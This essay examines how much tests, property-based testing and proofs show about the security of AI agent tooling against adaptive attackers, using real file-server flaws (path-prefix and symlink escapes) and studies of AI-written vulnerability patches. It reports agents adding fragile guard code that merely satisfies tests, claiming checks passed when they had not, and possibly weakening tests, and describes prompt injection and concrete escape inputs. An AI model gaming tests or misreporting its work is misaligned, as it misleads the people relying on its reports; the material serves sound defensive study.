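# What software tests can show about security against an adaptive AI attacker

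## What does a security claim assert, and what does an adaptive AI attacker change?

Software testing means running a program on selected inputs and comparing what it does with what it should do. In example-based testing, programmers write down specific inputs and the results they expect. In property-based testing, they state a general rule and use a second program to generate random inputs that check it. Fuzzing runs a program on many automatically generated inputs and monitors it for failures. A formal proof instead uses machine-checked logic to show that a program meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do. Software makers cite all four as evidence that a product is secure.

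Some of that software now serves AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating other programs. Agent tooling is the software through which an agent acts, such as file and command tools, tool servers, permission checks and sandboxes. Its makers have to plan for agents that go wrong on their own and for outsiders who steer an agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads. They also have to plan for attackers whose own capable models can read the defence, watch how it responds and search it for gaps. How much a passed test, an uneventful fuzzing run or a proof shows about security against such attackers depends first on what a security claim asserts.

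### The parts of a claim

The maker of a tool that reads and writes files for an AI agent might promise that it touches only files inside an allowed directory, such as "/data/work". One real example is the reference file server published by the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside programs. The software-security company Socket reproduces an earlier version of the server's package page, which says the server "will only allow operations within directories specified via args", meaning the directories the user lists when starting it.

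A security claim is a statement that a named system keeps a named property against a named kind of attacker with a stated attack budget. The budget is the attempts, time, computing power and access the attacker is assumed to have. The sentence on the package page covers the system and, loosely, the property, but leaves out the attacker and the budget.

The property itself is also ambiguous. "Inside the directory" could mean that the path in the request starts there, that the file at the end of the path lies there, or that nothing stored anywhere else ever changes. A symbolic link, which is a directory entry that redirects to another location, can make a path that starts in "/data/work" end somewhere else, so the first meaning can hold while the second fails. A hard link gives one file two equally valid names, one of which may lie inside the directory and the other outside, so an edit can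 satisfy the second meaning and violate the third. *filesystem*, the server's 2026 documentation, warns that the server checks the name in the request and not every name the file has, so an edit to a hard-linked file also changes it outside the allowed directories. The package manager pnpm routinely creates such links. The earlier one-sentence promise is too vague to determine whether such an edit breaks it. On Windows the server also refuses reserved device names, which open a device where the user expects a file, and alternate data streams, which hold data that no directory listing shows.

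The system boundary determines which components the claim covers. The file server runs under a user's account, on an operating system, at the request of a client application. Under the 2025 version of the protocol, the client can replace the allowed directories while the server is running, unless the operator has turned on an option that restricts the replacement. So the claim "the server stays inside the directories on its command line" is false if the client counts as a possible attacker, but may be true if the client is trusted and inside the boundary.

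Attackers differ mainly in access. One may only be able to plant text in a document that the agent will later read, while another may have an account on the same machine and be able to create links there. The Model Context Protocol project's repository page describes its file server as offering "Secure file operations with configurable access controls". The page also warns that the reference servers are educational examples, not production-ready, and that developers should choose safeguards to fit their own threat model. The disclaimer is fair, but it leaves each user to specify which attackers the file server should be secure against.

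### Every input against one input

A fully specified security claim is a universal statement: *for every input x within the attacker's reach, property P holds when the system processes x.* The input includes everything the attacker can influence, such as the text of a request, earlier requests, their timing, and the links that already exist on the disk. One x for which P fails refutes the claim. A passing test shows only that P held for one x, so passing tests establish the claim only if they cover every x within the attacker's reach.

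Tests can almost never cover every possible input. Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) considers a hardware circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. It has 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, and at tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. A file tool has far more possible inputs. An alphabet of forty characters yields about 10³² paths of exactly twenty characters, even without varying the links on the disk. Dijkstra's often-quoted conclusion was that testing can be used to "show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". He made the same remark in an August 1969 working paper, *Structured programming*, and added that a proof of correctness should therefore depend only on the program text.

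Taken literally, the remark is too strong. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* gives two exceptions: a function with few enough inputs can be tested on all of them, and a test does settle the question for the inputs it ran. A further qualification, from Dijkstra's own argument, matters more for security. He despaired of testing mechanisms treated as black boxes, where whole classes of critical inputs may go untested because nobody knows they are classes. Someone who looks inside may be able to show that the code treats all paths of a certain kind alike, so that one test can stand for all of them. The conclusion then depends mostly on the argument about the code, and tests can miss a flaw wherever that argument is wrong.

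### Two flaws in a real file server

The simplest way to keep a tool inside "/data/work" is to check that each requested path begins with those characters. A programmer might test this by requesting a file in "/data/work", which the tool correctly opens, and one in somebody's home directory, which it correctly refuses. But "/data/work-private" also begins with "/data/work", so the check admits a neighbouring directory that the user never meant to share. The programmer wrongly assumed that the code treats all outside paths alike.

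The reference file server had exactly this flaw. Elad Beber, a researcher at the security company Cymulate, reported it and a second flaw on 30 March 2025. According to Beber's *EscapeRoute*, the vendor acknowledged the report on 1 May and released a patch on 1 July. Both flaws are listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) describes the first as a bypass through a "colliding path prefix" and rates it 9.6 out of 10, or critical. NVD's *CVE-2025-53109 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, lists the second as link following, with a rating of 7.3, or high. The difference between the ratings means little because they come from different versions of the scoring system. Beber also rates the first flaw 7.3.

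The second flaw is more instructive because the programmers had anticipated the danger. The server resolved symbolic links to their real location and compared that location with the allowed directories, so a reviewer looking for a link check would have found one. If the location was outside those directories, the server raised an error. But the surrounding code treated any error as a sign that the file did not exist yet, and fell back on a weaker check that looked only at the folder containing the link. Beber showed that if that folder was allowed, the server accepted a link it had just correctly rejected, which gave access to any file the server's account could reach.

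More than a year later, a related weakness was found in a different file server. Eve (2026), who signs as "Automated security researcher", reported on a public security mailing list that the server refused a direct request to read an outside file through a link, but its search function returned text from the same file. The search had applied the containment check only to its starting folder, not to each entry below it. Eve also examined the reference server and found that it now rechecks the real location of every entry. Exploiting the weakness requires a link inside the allowed directory, so it again matters who can put one there.

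### Why ordinary failure rates do not carry over

A maker might answer that thousands of people had used the file server without trouble. For accidental failures that is real evidence. To see why it says so little about attacks, write Q(x) for the probability that input x occurs in ordinary use. This distribution is the program's operational profile. Let F be the set of inputs on which the program violates its property. The probability that a random request fails is then

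p = Σ Q(x), summed over all x in F.

The sum can be tiny either because F is empty or because ordinary users hardly ever send the inputs in F. Suppose one request in a hundred million happens to name a neighbouring directory with a matching prefix. A service that handles a million requests a day will then fail about once in a hundred days, and its operators may reasonably call it reliable. An attacker who knows about the prefix check needs only one request to make it fail. The program and F are unchanged, but the attacker has replaced Q with a distribution that puts all its weight on a member of F, so the failure probability is 1.

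A measured failure rate p does transfer to an attacker under one condition. If no input is more than c times as likely to come from the attacker as from ordinary use, the attacker's chance of causing a failure is at most c times p. For an attacker who sends a single chosen input x, however, c is 1/Q(x). With the numbers above, c is a hundred million and the bound is 1, which rules nothing out. The condition is useful only where something outside the program keeps the attacker's inputs close to the ordinary ones, and few designs offer that.

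Dijkstra asked why anyone should require a multiplier to get all 2⁵⁴ products right when it will compute only a tiny fraction of them in its lifetime. He answered that nobody knows in advance which ones it will have to compute. The reason is stronger under attack, because the attacker chooses which ones it computes.

### What an adaptive attacker does, and what a model adds

Few attackers know a member of F at the start. They have to search, and how they search makes a great difference. An adaptive attacker is one who knows the defence, sees the results of earlier attempts and revises the next attempt accordingly. Let qₖ be the probability that attempt number k succeeds, given that all the earlier ones failed. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

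1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) ⋯ (1 − qₙ).

For blind guessing, qₖ stays roughly constant. If it is one in ten thousand, the chance of at least one success is about 1% after a hundred attempts, 63% after ten thousand, and more than 99% after fifty thousand. For an adaptive attacker, qₖ tends to rise because the attacker can also learn from refusals. The code that Beber reproduces from the flawed version of the reference server shows that the error message for a forbidden path listed the allowed directories, so one failed request was enough to reveal the prefix the attacker needed.

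Human attackers have always been able to work this way. In principle, a capable language model adds a combination of abilities that used to be expensive. It can read the source code, where a prefix comparison takes up a single line. It can infer unwritten rules from names, comments and documentation, such as the rule that a search function should respect the same limits as a read function. It can also run many attempts in parallel, so n depends more on computing power than on the patience of skilled people. If its signature is accurate, Eve's report is a small example, in which an automated system built the server, ran it and compared two of its functions.

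Automated security tools have mostly lacked this combination. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (Wienczkowski, 2026) reviews 55 peer-reviewed studies and sorts them into two groups with little overlap. In the first, tools build detailed models of a program's structure but apply fixed rules and learn nothing from the results. In the second, tools, mainly fuzzers, refine their inputs after every run but treat the program as a black box. Wienczkowski does not think language models had combined the two approaches, because the test generators in his sample read source code as plain text, without the control-flow and data-flow graphs that program analysis supplies. However, his sample excludes preprints and technical reports, and most of its language-model work concerns generating tests for developers. It is therefore weak evidence about how well a current model can break into software,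 which needs to be measured directly.

Limited access to the live system restricts an attacker's search less than one might hope. An attacker who reaches a file tool only through a planted document may get one attempt on the victim's machine and never see the outcome. But the reference server is a free public package, so anyone can install a copy, attack it as often as their resources allow, and save the one real attempt for an input that worked on the copy. A budget that counts only attempts against the live system therefore leaves out most of the search.

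How much a more capable attacker matters depends on how strong the security claim is. If a maker correctly claims that no input an attacker can supply violates P, the attacker's skill is irrelevant, because the claim already covers every input the attacker could find. Most practical claims are only that an attacker with a certain budget is unlikely to succeed. Evidence for such a claim becomes less useful as attackers become more capable. Five years of failed attacks by people support a claim about the effort those people spent, but a search a thousand times larger may still break the same, unchanged program.

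### Deciding what counts as an escape

Attackers and testers both need to recognise a failure when they see one. Testers use the term "oracle" for whatever decides whether an observed behaviour is right or wrong. Donaldson (2026) explains the oracle problem as the difficulty of knowing whether an output is correct, even when generating random inputs is trivial. Donaldson worked on compilers for graphics chips, where the language standard allows enough variation in rounding that there is no single correct image to compare with.

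A file tool poses a different difficulty, because an escape from the allowed directory causes no crash. The tool returns the contents of a file, as it is meant to, and a monitor that watches for crashes records a success. The oracle therefore has to determine where the file really was. If it uses the same prefix comparison as the program, it will approve the flaw every time. In Beber's experiments, the agent, Anthropic's model Claude, first carried out the forbidden access like any other request. The file's contents gave no sign of the escape, and Claude's output mentioned a possible security vulnerability only when it checked the path against the server's own list of allowed directories.

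Metamorphic testing, which Donaldson used for his compilers, is a partial remedy. Testers who cannot say what the right output is can still check whether related inputs give suitably related outputs. For the file tool, two spellings of the same location should get the same verdict, and a search should never return text from a file that the tool refuses to read directly. The second rule would have exposed the flaw that Eve reported, without a full definition of "inside". But such rules catch only inconsistency, so a tool that wrongly admits "/data/work-private" through every one of its functions passes them all.

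Judging outputs is easier for an attacker than for a tester. An attacker who wants a particular password file only has to recognize it, while a tester has to judge every output, including awkward cases such as the hard-linked file, where the maker may never have decided what the right answer is.

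## What does a passing suite of example-based tests establish?

A passing suite of example-based tests establishes that one version of the program gave the expected result on each listed input, in the environment where the suite ran. This is narrow but useful, because programmers change code constantly and a suite that runs after every change catches regressions, which are cases that used to work and no longer do. For example, after the maintainers of a file tool fix the comparison that let "/data/work-private" through, they can add a test that requests a file there and expects a refusal. The test will fail if anyone later restores the old comparison.

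### Five tests for the allowed directory

Take a simplified version of the check in the flawed reference server, with three steps:

1. Simplify the requested path by working out any "..", and refuse it unless it begins with "/data/work".
2. Follow any links to the file's real location. Accept the request if that location begins with "/data/work", and otherwise raise an error.
3. After any error in step 2, including the one for a file that does not exist yet, find the real location of the folder that should contain the file. Accept the request if that location begins with "/data/work", and otherwise refuse it.

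A careful programmer might write these five tests:

| Request | Situation | Expected | What the check does |
|---|---|---|---|
| /data/work/notes.txt | ordinary file | accept | step 2 accepts |
| /home/ana/letter.txt | file elsewhere | refuse | step 1 refuses |
| /data/work/../../etc/passwd | attempt to climb out | refuse | step 1 refuses |
| /data/work/new.txt | file not yet created | accept | step 3 accepts |
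| /data/work/shared/letter.txt | "shared" is a link to /home/ana | refuse | step 2 raises an error, step 3 refuses |

All five tests pass, but both of the server's flaws remain. A request for "/data/work-private/keys.txt" satisfies steps 1 and 2 because it starts with "/data/work". A link at "/data/work/report" to "/etc/passwd" correctly causes an error in step 2, but step 3 then accepts it because the folder containing the link is "/data/work".

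Programmers commonly measure a suite's strength by coverage, the share of a program's code, branches or states that the tests have exercised. These five tests take every branch of the check, so their branch coverage is 100%. Low coverage reveals code that no test has run, but full branch coverage shows only that each branch ran at least once, on some input. The link flaw occurs when step 2 rejects a link and step 3 then accepts it, and the tests exercised those two outcomes only in separate requests. Path coverage, a stricter measure, counts combinations of branches, so it would have required a test of this one. But twenty yes-or-no branches in a row allow about a million paths, so testers can rarely achieve full path coverage for a whole program. No kind of coverage points to the prefix flaw, because the fault is a comparison missing from the code.

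Mutation testing measures how well a suite detects faults. A tool plants small faults in the program one at a time, for instance by forcing a condition to be always true, and reruns the suite after each. The score is the share of altered programs, called mutants, that make at least one test fail. Forcing each of the three conditions above to be always true and then always false produces six mutants, and the five tests catch four of them. One of the two survivors is a version of step 1 that lets every path through, which the tests miss because the later steps refuse the same requests. The other is a version of step 2, the link check, that raises an error every time. Investigating why that error changes no test result would bring a programmer close to finding the link flaw.

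Mutation testing gives no such hint about the prefix flaw, because the correct check needs a separator after "/data/work" and mutation tools mostly alter code that is already there. If the separator had been present, a mutant without it would have survived the five tests and prompted someone to write the missing test. A high score therefore shows that the suite would detect many small changes to the current code, which is of limited use if that code is wrong.

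### How passing tests bound a failure rate

Passing tests support a broader conclusion if the tester draws the inputs at random from the operational profile, so that the tests resemble ordinary use. If the program fails on a fraction p of such inputs, the chance that N independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/N when N is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 passes, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, meaning that a program with a higher failure rate would pass all 3,000 tests less than one time in twenty. Five random passes would support only a bound of 45%, and the five tests above support no such bound because the programmer picked them.

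Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, insist that test cases be selected at random from ordinary use. They add that nobody knows how to convert a reliability figure for one environment into a figure for another, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. This is a problem for agent tooling because the requests come from a language model, so the mix of requests may shift whenever the operator changes the model or its instructions.

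Very low failure rates are also hard to establish by testing. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system whose chance of failing during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. If a system just met that requirement, a test of a single copy would take about 1.14 million years, on average, to produce the first failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, it would still take 114 years.

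Fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating from the trend doesn't help enough either. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from earlier experimenters, who had recorded a program's failure rate as they removed its bugs one by one. The trend implied that testers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met the target, and that the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. In the test records of one command-and-control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Littlewood and Strigini also calculate that an observer with no prior knowledge who has seen a program run for some period without failure should give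 it only a 50% chance of running that long again without failure.

Computing has become much cheaper since then, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that far more simulated testing is now feasible. They argue that the doubt is then about the oracle and the harness, the small program that passes inputs to the code under test. They also deny that they set a fixed numerical limit, as others had understood them to do, because the feasible amount of testing varies between systems.

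A file tool is one of the easier cases. Showing that it fails on fewer than one request in a hundred million takes about 300 million passing tests, which run in three and a half days at a thousand a second. The maker would still need 300 million representative requests and an oracle that recognises an escape. With both, the tests would probably expose a prefix flaw that ordinary users trigger once in a hundred million requests.

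### One failing value among 2⁶⁴

Suppose a programmer has left a shortcut in the tool that skips the directory check if a 64-bit number in the request equals a certain constant. If ordinary requests carry random numbers, the failure rate is one in 2⁶⁴. A tester who tries random values needs 2⁶⁴ attempts on average to hit the constant, or about 585,000 years at a million attempts a second. After a year without a failure, the 3/N rule gives a bound of about one in ten trillion. The bound is correct, and the true rate is more than a million times lower.

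An attacker who reads the constant in the code can put it in the first request. More random testing therefore lowers the bound on the failure rate but leaves this attacker's chance of success at 100%. Even if the test inputs came from recorded attacks, the bound would not apply to an adaptive attacker, whose attempts are not independent draws from a fixed distribution.

Few real flaws are as well hidden from random testing as this one, and a tester who reads the code can find the constant as easily as an attacker can. A coverage report would also help, because it would show that no random test had taken the branch that skips the check. Coverage would not reveal the prefix flaw, because the forbidden request runs through the same code as a permitted one.

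### Repairs that pass their tests

Recent research on AI-written software repairs measures how much a few passing tests can miss. The usual test of a repair is an example-based one that runs an exploit, an input known to trigger the flaw, and passes if the exploit no longer works. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a 2026 study by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password, examined AI-written repairs for six vulnerabilities. The vulnerabilities were disclosed between late March and mid-May 2026, so they were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Each had an official fix that touched several files, functions or code paths. One vulnerability let prompt injection cause Google's Gemini CLI, itself an AI agent, to execute an attacker's code.

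1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports on 6,480 patches by two coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with ChatGPT 5.5. The agents worked under varying instructions, some with deliberately wrong information about the cause or the fix. The paper excludes 400 attempts in which a model appeared to have looked for the official fix. A fresh session of the model that wrote each remaining patch graded it against the official fix, as did the other model, and the paper averages their grades. By these grades, 26.0% of the patches removed the vulnerability cleanly, 20.1% removed it but wrongly changed how the program behaved, and 53.9% left it open, added a new one, or both.

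Mierczuk and colleagues report that the models often "added fragile guard code that satisfied tests" without fixing the cause. In Spring AI, a framework for building AI applications, for example, attackers could get their own expressions evaluated as code. Both models often escaped certain characters in the input, which blocked the known exploit but left the unsafe evaluator exposed to attackers who could phrase the input differently. A sound fix would have replaced the evaluator with a restricted one. More than a third of the patches that counted as fixes were fragile in this way.

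The exact percentages are doubtful. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, summarises a review by the security company Trail of Bits. The reviewers objected that some prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix or prohibited testing, and that the models ran only at default reasoning settings. In their own count, 2,634 of 3,067 patches, or 86%, blocked the supplied exploit. They also warned that this figure greatly overstates how many flaws were repaired, because a patch can block one exploit without being a full fix. The 86% covers only some of the patches, so it is not directly comparable with the 26%, but both sides agree that a patch can pass the exploit test and still leave the flaw.

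*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is better evidence on this point because it judges patches by running the patched programs. It gave 11 agents 213 repair tasks in C and C++ programs. The three best agents passed the original exploit test in more than 97% of tasks, but their pass rates fell to between 75% and 82% when the researchers added more crashing inputs for the same vulnerability. Only about half the patches succeeded when the patched program also had to behave correctly on harmless inputs and pass the project's unit tests. These rates are not typical of all repairs, because the researchers chose flaws whose cause lies outside the functions shown in the crash report.

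A flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, illustrates the problem. The mruby compiler packed the arguments of certain calls incorrectly, and the program crashed later, when a different component read them. An agent added a guard where the program crashed. This stopped the reported crash in string slicing, but a similar operation on arrays still triggered the flaw, and some calls that had not crashed continued to use the wrong arguments.

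Better examples detect more of these patches. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, collected 112 old bugs and the tests that developers had added alongside their fixes. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, reports that the newest model in their comparison stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the developers' tests only about 61% of the time. Not all of that gap concerns security. In one PHP bug, a function crashed on an unusual mix of argument types. A defensive patch stopped the crash by rejecting all mixed arguments, including combinations that PHP is supposed to accept. It passed the exploit test and the existing regression tests, and failed only the developers' new test, which checked a legitimate mixed call.

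None of these tests involves an attacker who responds to the repair. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026), AI agents took turns attacking and defending the same software. After the original exploit stopped working, at least one other exploit succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals, or about 18%. This is not the failure rate of finished patches, because some intervals covered half-finished repairs and many came from the same continuing sessions. In one round that the researchers examined closely, a test confirmed that the original exploit no longer worked. The attacking agent then read the patch, and a later test showed a successful attack. The attacker won 115 of 117 rounds, but this is weaker evidence because a round also counted as an attacker win if the repair failed to build or broke the program's functions.

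### When the same model writes the code and the tests

A test cannot expose a mistake that its author also made when writing the expected result. If a model writes a prefix comparison on the assumption that every path beginning with "/data/work" is inside that directory, it may also write a test that expects "/data/work-private/keys.txt" to be accepted. More probably, it will write no test for the neighbouring directory. Either way, the suite passes because the code and the tests rest on the same wrong assumption.

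Engineers met this problem long before language models, when they hoped that separately written versions of a program would fail on different inputs. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which such versions improved reliability, but by much less than independent failures would have implied. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Having a different model or person write the tests should therefore help, but multiplying the two error rates would wrongly assume that the errors are independent. Independence is even less plausible for two sessions of the same model, which share their training and perhaps their instructions.

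A wrong assumption can also come from the guidance a model receives or the answer key a grader uses. In FLAWED, the share of clean fixes was 31% when the models received carefully checked guidance and 15% when the guidance was wrong. According to flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a blog post fiercely hostile to the study, the graders' answer key for the Linux flaw in the sample was an early version of the official fix, containing an error that the maintainers soon corrected. By the post's account of the paper, 248 patches reproduced the error and the graders caught only 24 of them. The automated grades agreed with the researchers' own review 65.9% of the time, according to the same account.

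An agent's report that its checks passed is weak evidence for the same reason. In a small sample of records from the study by Heldt and colleagues, agents claimed ten times that a repair to previously undisclosed flaws had passed both security and functional checks. Seven of those repairs scored below full marks on independent tests. Another session of the same model may repeat such an error. An agent with write access to the suite might also weaken a test to make it pass, and the same risk applies to proof checks. Tests from an outside source, such as the maintainers' own or those based on a written specification, are stronger evidence because their expected results do not depend on the agent's understanding of the code.

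### A test made from a known attack

Passing tests provide some evidence of security against attackers. If a program always behaves the same way on the same input and disk contents, a test that replays an exploit and sees it fail proves that this exploit does not work on this version under those conditions. A larger attack budget does not change that result. Where timing matters, one replay is weaker evidence, so Le and colleagues ran each exploit ten times. Keeping the test in the suite also protects against later changes that reopen the vulnerability. Many attackers use published exploits unmodified, and passing a suite that replays every known exploit is direct evidence of security against those attackers.

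An adaptive attacker will change the exploit, so it matters how far a passing result extends beyond the exact input tested. For the prefix flaw, a test on "/data/work-private" passes even if the programmer has only banned that one name. Adding tests on "/data/work2" and "/data/workshop" would expose the ban, just as the extra crashing inputs in PatchBench exposed superficial patches. If the new code instead requires either an exact match with "/data/work" or a "/" immediately after it, anyone reading the code can see that step 1 refuses every neighbouring directory, whatever its name. The tests then confirm that the program behaves as expected on the names tried, but the conclusion about all other names comes from reading the code.

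## What does property-based testing add?

A programmer who writes tests for "/data/work2" and "/data/workshop" has to think of each name separately. In property-based testing, a program called a generator produces the names. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) introduced the method through a small library for the programming language Haskell. Most common languages now have similar libraries, such as Hypothesis for Python.

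### From a rule to a small counterexample

Testing a function that sorts lists of whole numbers takes four steps:

1. State a property, such as "the output is in ascending order".
2. Write a generator, here one that produces random lists, including empty ones and ones with repeated or negative numbers.
3. Run the function on many generated lists and check the property each time. QuickCheck and Hypothesis both try 100 inputs by default.
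4. If a list breaks the property, shrink it, which means searching for a smaller list that still breaks it.

Shrinking matters because a random failing list may have forty entries, only two of which cause the failure. QuickCheck tries simpler variants of the failing input, moves to the first one that also fails, and repeats until no simpler variant fails. Hypothesis instead simplifies the generator's random choices and reruns the generator on them, so every smaller input still satisfies any rules the generator enforces (MacIver and Donaldson, 2020, *Test-case reduction via test-case generation*).

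A test can only detect faults that break the property it checks. A sorting function that loses half the entries can pass the test above. Detecting that fault needs a second property, that the output contains the same numbers as the input.

The generator can also weaken a test, in a way that is harder to notice. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts a number into a sorted list. QuickCheck generated random lists, discarded the unsorted ones and reported 100 passes. But 43% of the tests had inserted a number into an empty list, and in a similar run only 19 of the 100 lists had more than one entry. Short random lists are much more likely to be sorted than long ones, so discarding the unsorted lists had removed most of the longer ones. They solved the problem with a generator that builds only sorted lists. They warned that programmers who don't check what their generators produce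 risk "a false sense of security from a large number of inadequate tests".

### A generator for the allowed directory

The file tool's containment property is that no request ever returns data from a file outside "/data/work". A tester can put a different random marker in every outside file and fail the test if a marker appears in a response. This check doesn't compare paths, so it cannot repeat the program's mistake about prefixes. For write requests, the tester compares the outside files before and after the request. Both checks need only one run of the tool per input.

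Suppose the generator writes "/data/" followed by twelve random letters, creates a directory of that name, and requests a marked file in it. The flawed prefix check leaks the file only if the random name begins with "work", which happens about once in 457,000 tests, so a default run of 100 tests would almost certainly pass. If the allowed directory had a ten-letter name, such as "workspaces", the probability would be 26⁻¹⁰ per test. At a million tests a second, finding the leak would take about four and a half years on average.

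A different generator starts from the allowed path and appends random letters. Every directory it creates is a neighbour that shares the allowed path's prefix, so the first test fails, and shrinking reduces the name to something like "/data/worka". The program, the property and the oracle are the same as before, but whoever wrote this generator suspected that names close to the allowed one might cause trouble.

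That suspicion can be vaguer than an example-based test requires. The five hand-written tests included a link to an outside folder, which the check handled correctly, but they missed the flaw in how it handled links to outside files. A programmer who only suspected that links might be a problem could write a generator that puts both kinds of link inside "/data/work", and it would find the flaw within a few tests. If the generator also chose randomly among the tool's functions, it could find a search function that follows links the read function refuses, even if nobody had thought of that combination. It would still miss any attack that needs something it never generates, such as the alternate data streams on Windows.

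### Secrecy takes two runs

A tool can keep every marker out of its responses and still leak information. If it returns "access denied" for an outside file that exists and "no such file" for one that does not, an attacker can learn which files exist. Neither response is wrong by itself, so the tester has to prepare two disks that are identical inside "/data/work" and different outside it, send the same request to both, and check that the responses match.

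Security researchers call this property noninterference, which means that changing the secrets must not change anything a public observer can see. More precisely, if two starting states differ only in their secrets, the final states must also differ only in data marked secret.

Hriţcu, Lampropoulos and colleagues (2014), in *Testing Noninterference, Quickly*, used QuickCheck to test designs for a simple simulated computer that labels every number public or secret. One counterexample to their first design was a pair of four-instruction programs that differed only in a secret number, 0 in one and 1 in the other. Each program stored a public 1 at the memory address given by its secret number, so anyone who could read the public memory could learn the secret from where the 1 was.

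Two states generated independently would almost never agree on all their public parts, so Hriţcu and colleagues generated one state, copied it and changed only the secrets in the copy. Choosing program instructions uniformly at random also worked poorly, because programs ran for less than half an instruction on average before stopping, usually because they tried to take a number from an empty stack. The best generator built each program while executing it, and added only instructions that would not crash the machine in its current state.

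The comparison of the generators used six deliberately introduced mistakes. For one, the simplest generator took 83 seconds on average to find a counterexample, and the best took under a millisecond. The simplest generator missed two others in the five minutes allowed, while the best found them in 4 milliseconds and 1.2 seconds. The best generator did so while running only about a seventh as many tests per second. The number of passing tests is therefore a poor measure of how thoroughly someone has searched for mistakes.

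The choice of property also affected how quickly QuickCheck found mistakes. After the researchers added jumps and procedure calls to the machine, QuickCheck failed to find one mistake in five minutes, even with this method of generation. When they strengthened the property so that the observer could also see the stack and the current position in the program, QuickCheck found it in 52 seconds on average. The fastest combination of property and generator they tried took less than a millisecond.

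A two-run test can detect a leak only if it changes something the tester compares. Hriţcu and colleagues considered only pairs of runs that both halted normally, so a secret that determines whether a program halts could leak unnoticed. Comparing the text of the file tool's responses would likewise miss a secret that affects only response time.

### Comparing an implementation with a model

Some rules are too intricate to state in a line or two. For these, differential testing uses a second implementation as the oracle, sending the same random inputs to both and investigating any disagreement. Amazon uses this method for Cedar, an open-source access-policy language that can also serve as a permission layer for AI agents. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of Cedar's main components. One is a short, readable model in Lean, a language for writing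 programs and machine-checked proofs about them. The other is the production code in Rust, which is about ten times as long. The team proves theorems about the model and then tests whether the production code behaves like it, running each test program for six hours a day, usually on millions of inputs.

Random testing had found 21 bugs by then. Ten came from comparisons with the model and eleven from ordinary properties, such as the rule that printing a policy and reading it back should give the same policy. Writing the model and its proofs uncovered four more. In one disagreement, the production code accepted octal numbers in network addresses and the model did not. In another, the model wrongly rejected a valid address. The two versions also measured string length in different units, and the team eventually dropped the feature as confusing. Comparing the two versions cannot reveal a mistake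 that both share.

Writing the generator again took much of the effort. Policies, data and requests generated independently would mostly refer to things that do not exist, and so would test only the error handling. The team's generator therefore starts with a schema, which defines the types of users, actions and resources, and creates everything else to fit it. Even when the tests covered every line, 35.5% of the policy conditions in a typical run were just "true" or "false", so the team added another generator to produce more varied expressions.

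Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that their random tests missed. Three involved malformed inputs, which the generators did not systematically produce, and three were in functions that no random test called. The other three required inputs that the generators failed to produce. One of these was a mistake in the production version of "in", the operator that policies use to check whether a user belongs to a group. Many access decisions depend on this check, and millions of random inputs a day had not exposed the error.

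### Properties proposed by language models

Good generators take a lot of work to write and maintain. *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (Ng, Mittelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Cedar team took about six months to produce a working draft of its hand-written generator of about 5,400 lines, and has changed it in 39 of the 41 months since its release. Researchers have therefore asked language models to write both the properties and the generators. In early experiments that Wienczkowski reviews, the models often proposed properties that were false or trivial, such as that a function returns the right type of value.

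Agents that read the code and run their own tests do better. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Opus 4.1 access to 100 Python packages containing 933 modules. The agent looked for properties stated in the code or its documentation, wrote Hypothesis tests for them, and examined each failure before reporting it. It produced 984 bug reports. The researchers reviewed 50 from the 80% that the model had ranked highest, and judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be worth reporting. Of the 21 reports with a perfect score on a later rubric, 18 were valid. Each report cost $5.56 on average, or roughly $10 per valid bug.

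One valid report concerned a hash function that gave the same output for every list, when it should have given different outputs for different inputs. Some false alarms arose because the agent guessed what the programmers intended. For example, an object in the "requests" library has "Dict" in its name and is built on Python's dictionary type, so the agent expected it to behave like a dictionary. A maintainer had explained years earlier that it was not meant to.

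In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent with Claude Opus 5 on ten programs, including the remote-login software OpenSSH and the database PostgreSQL. They filed 180 bug reports. Maintainers confirmed 65 new bugs and 44 that other people had reported independently, rejected 3 reports, and had not yet decided on the other 68. Few reports were rejected because a model had discarded false alarms and the researchers had read and reproduced each bug before filing it. In a separate sample of 30 unfiltered test failures, only 9 were real bugs. Of the 180 reports, 24 concerned crashes, uncaught exceptions or hangs, and the rest concerned wrong results. The study does not measure how many of the bugs an attacker could exploit.

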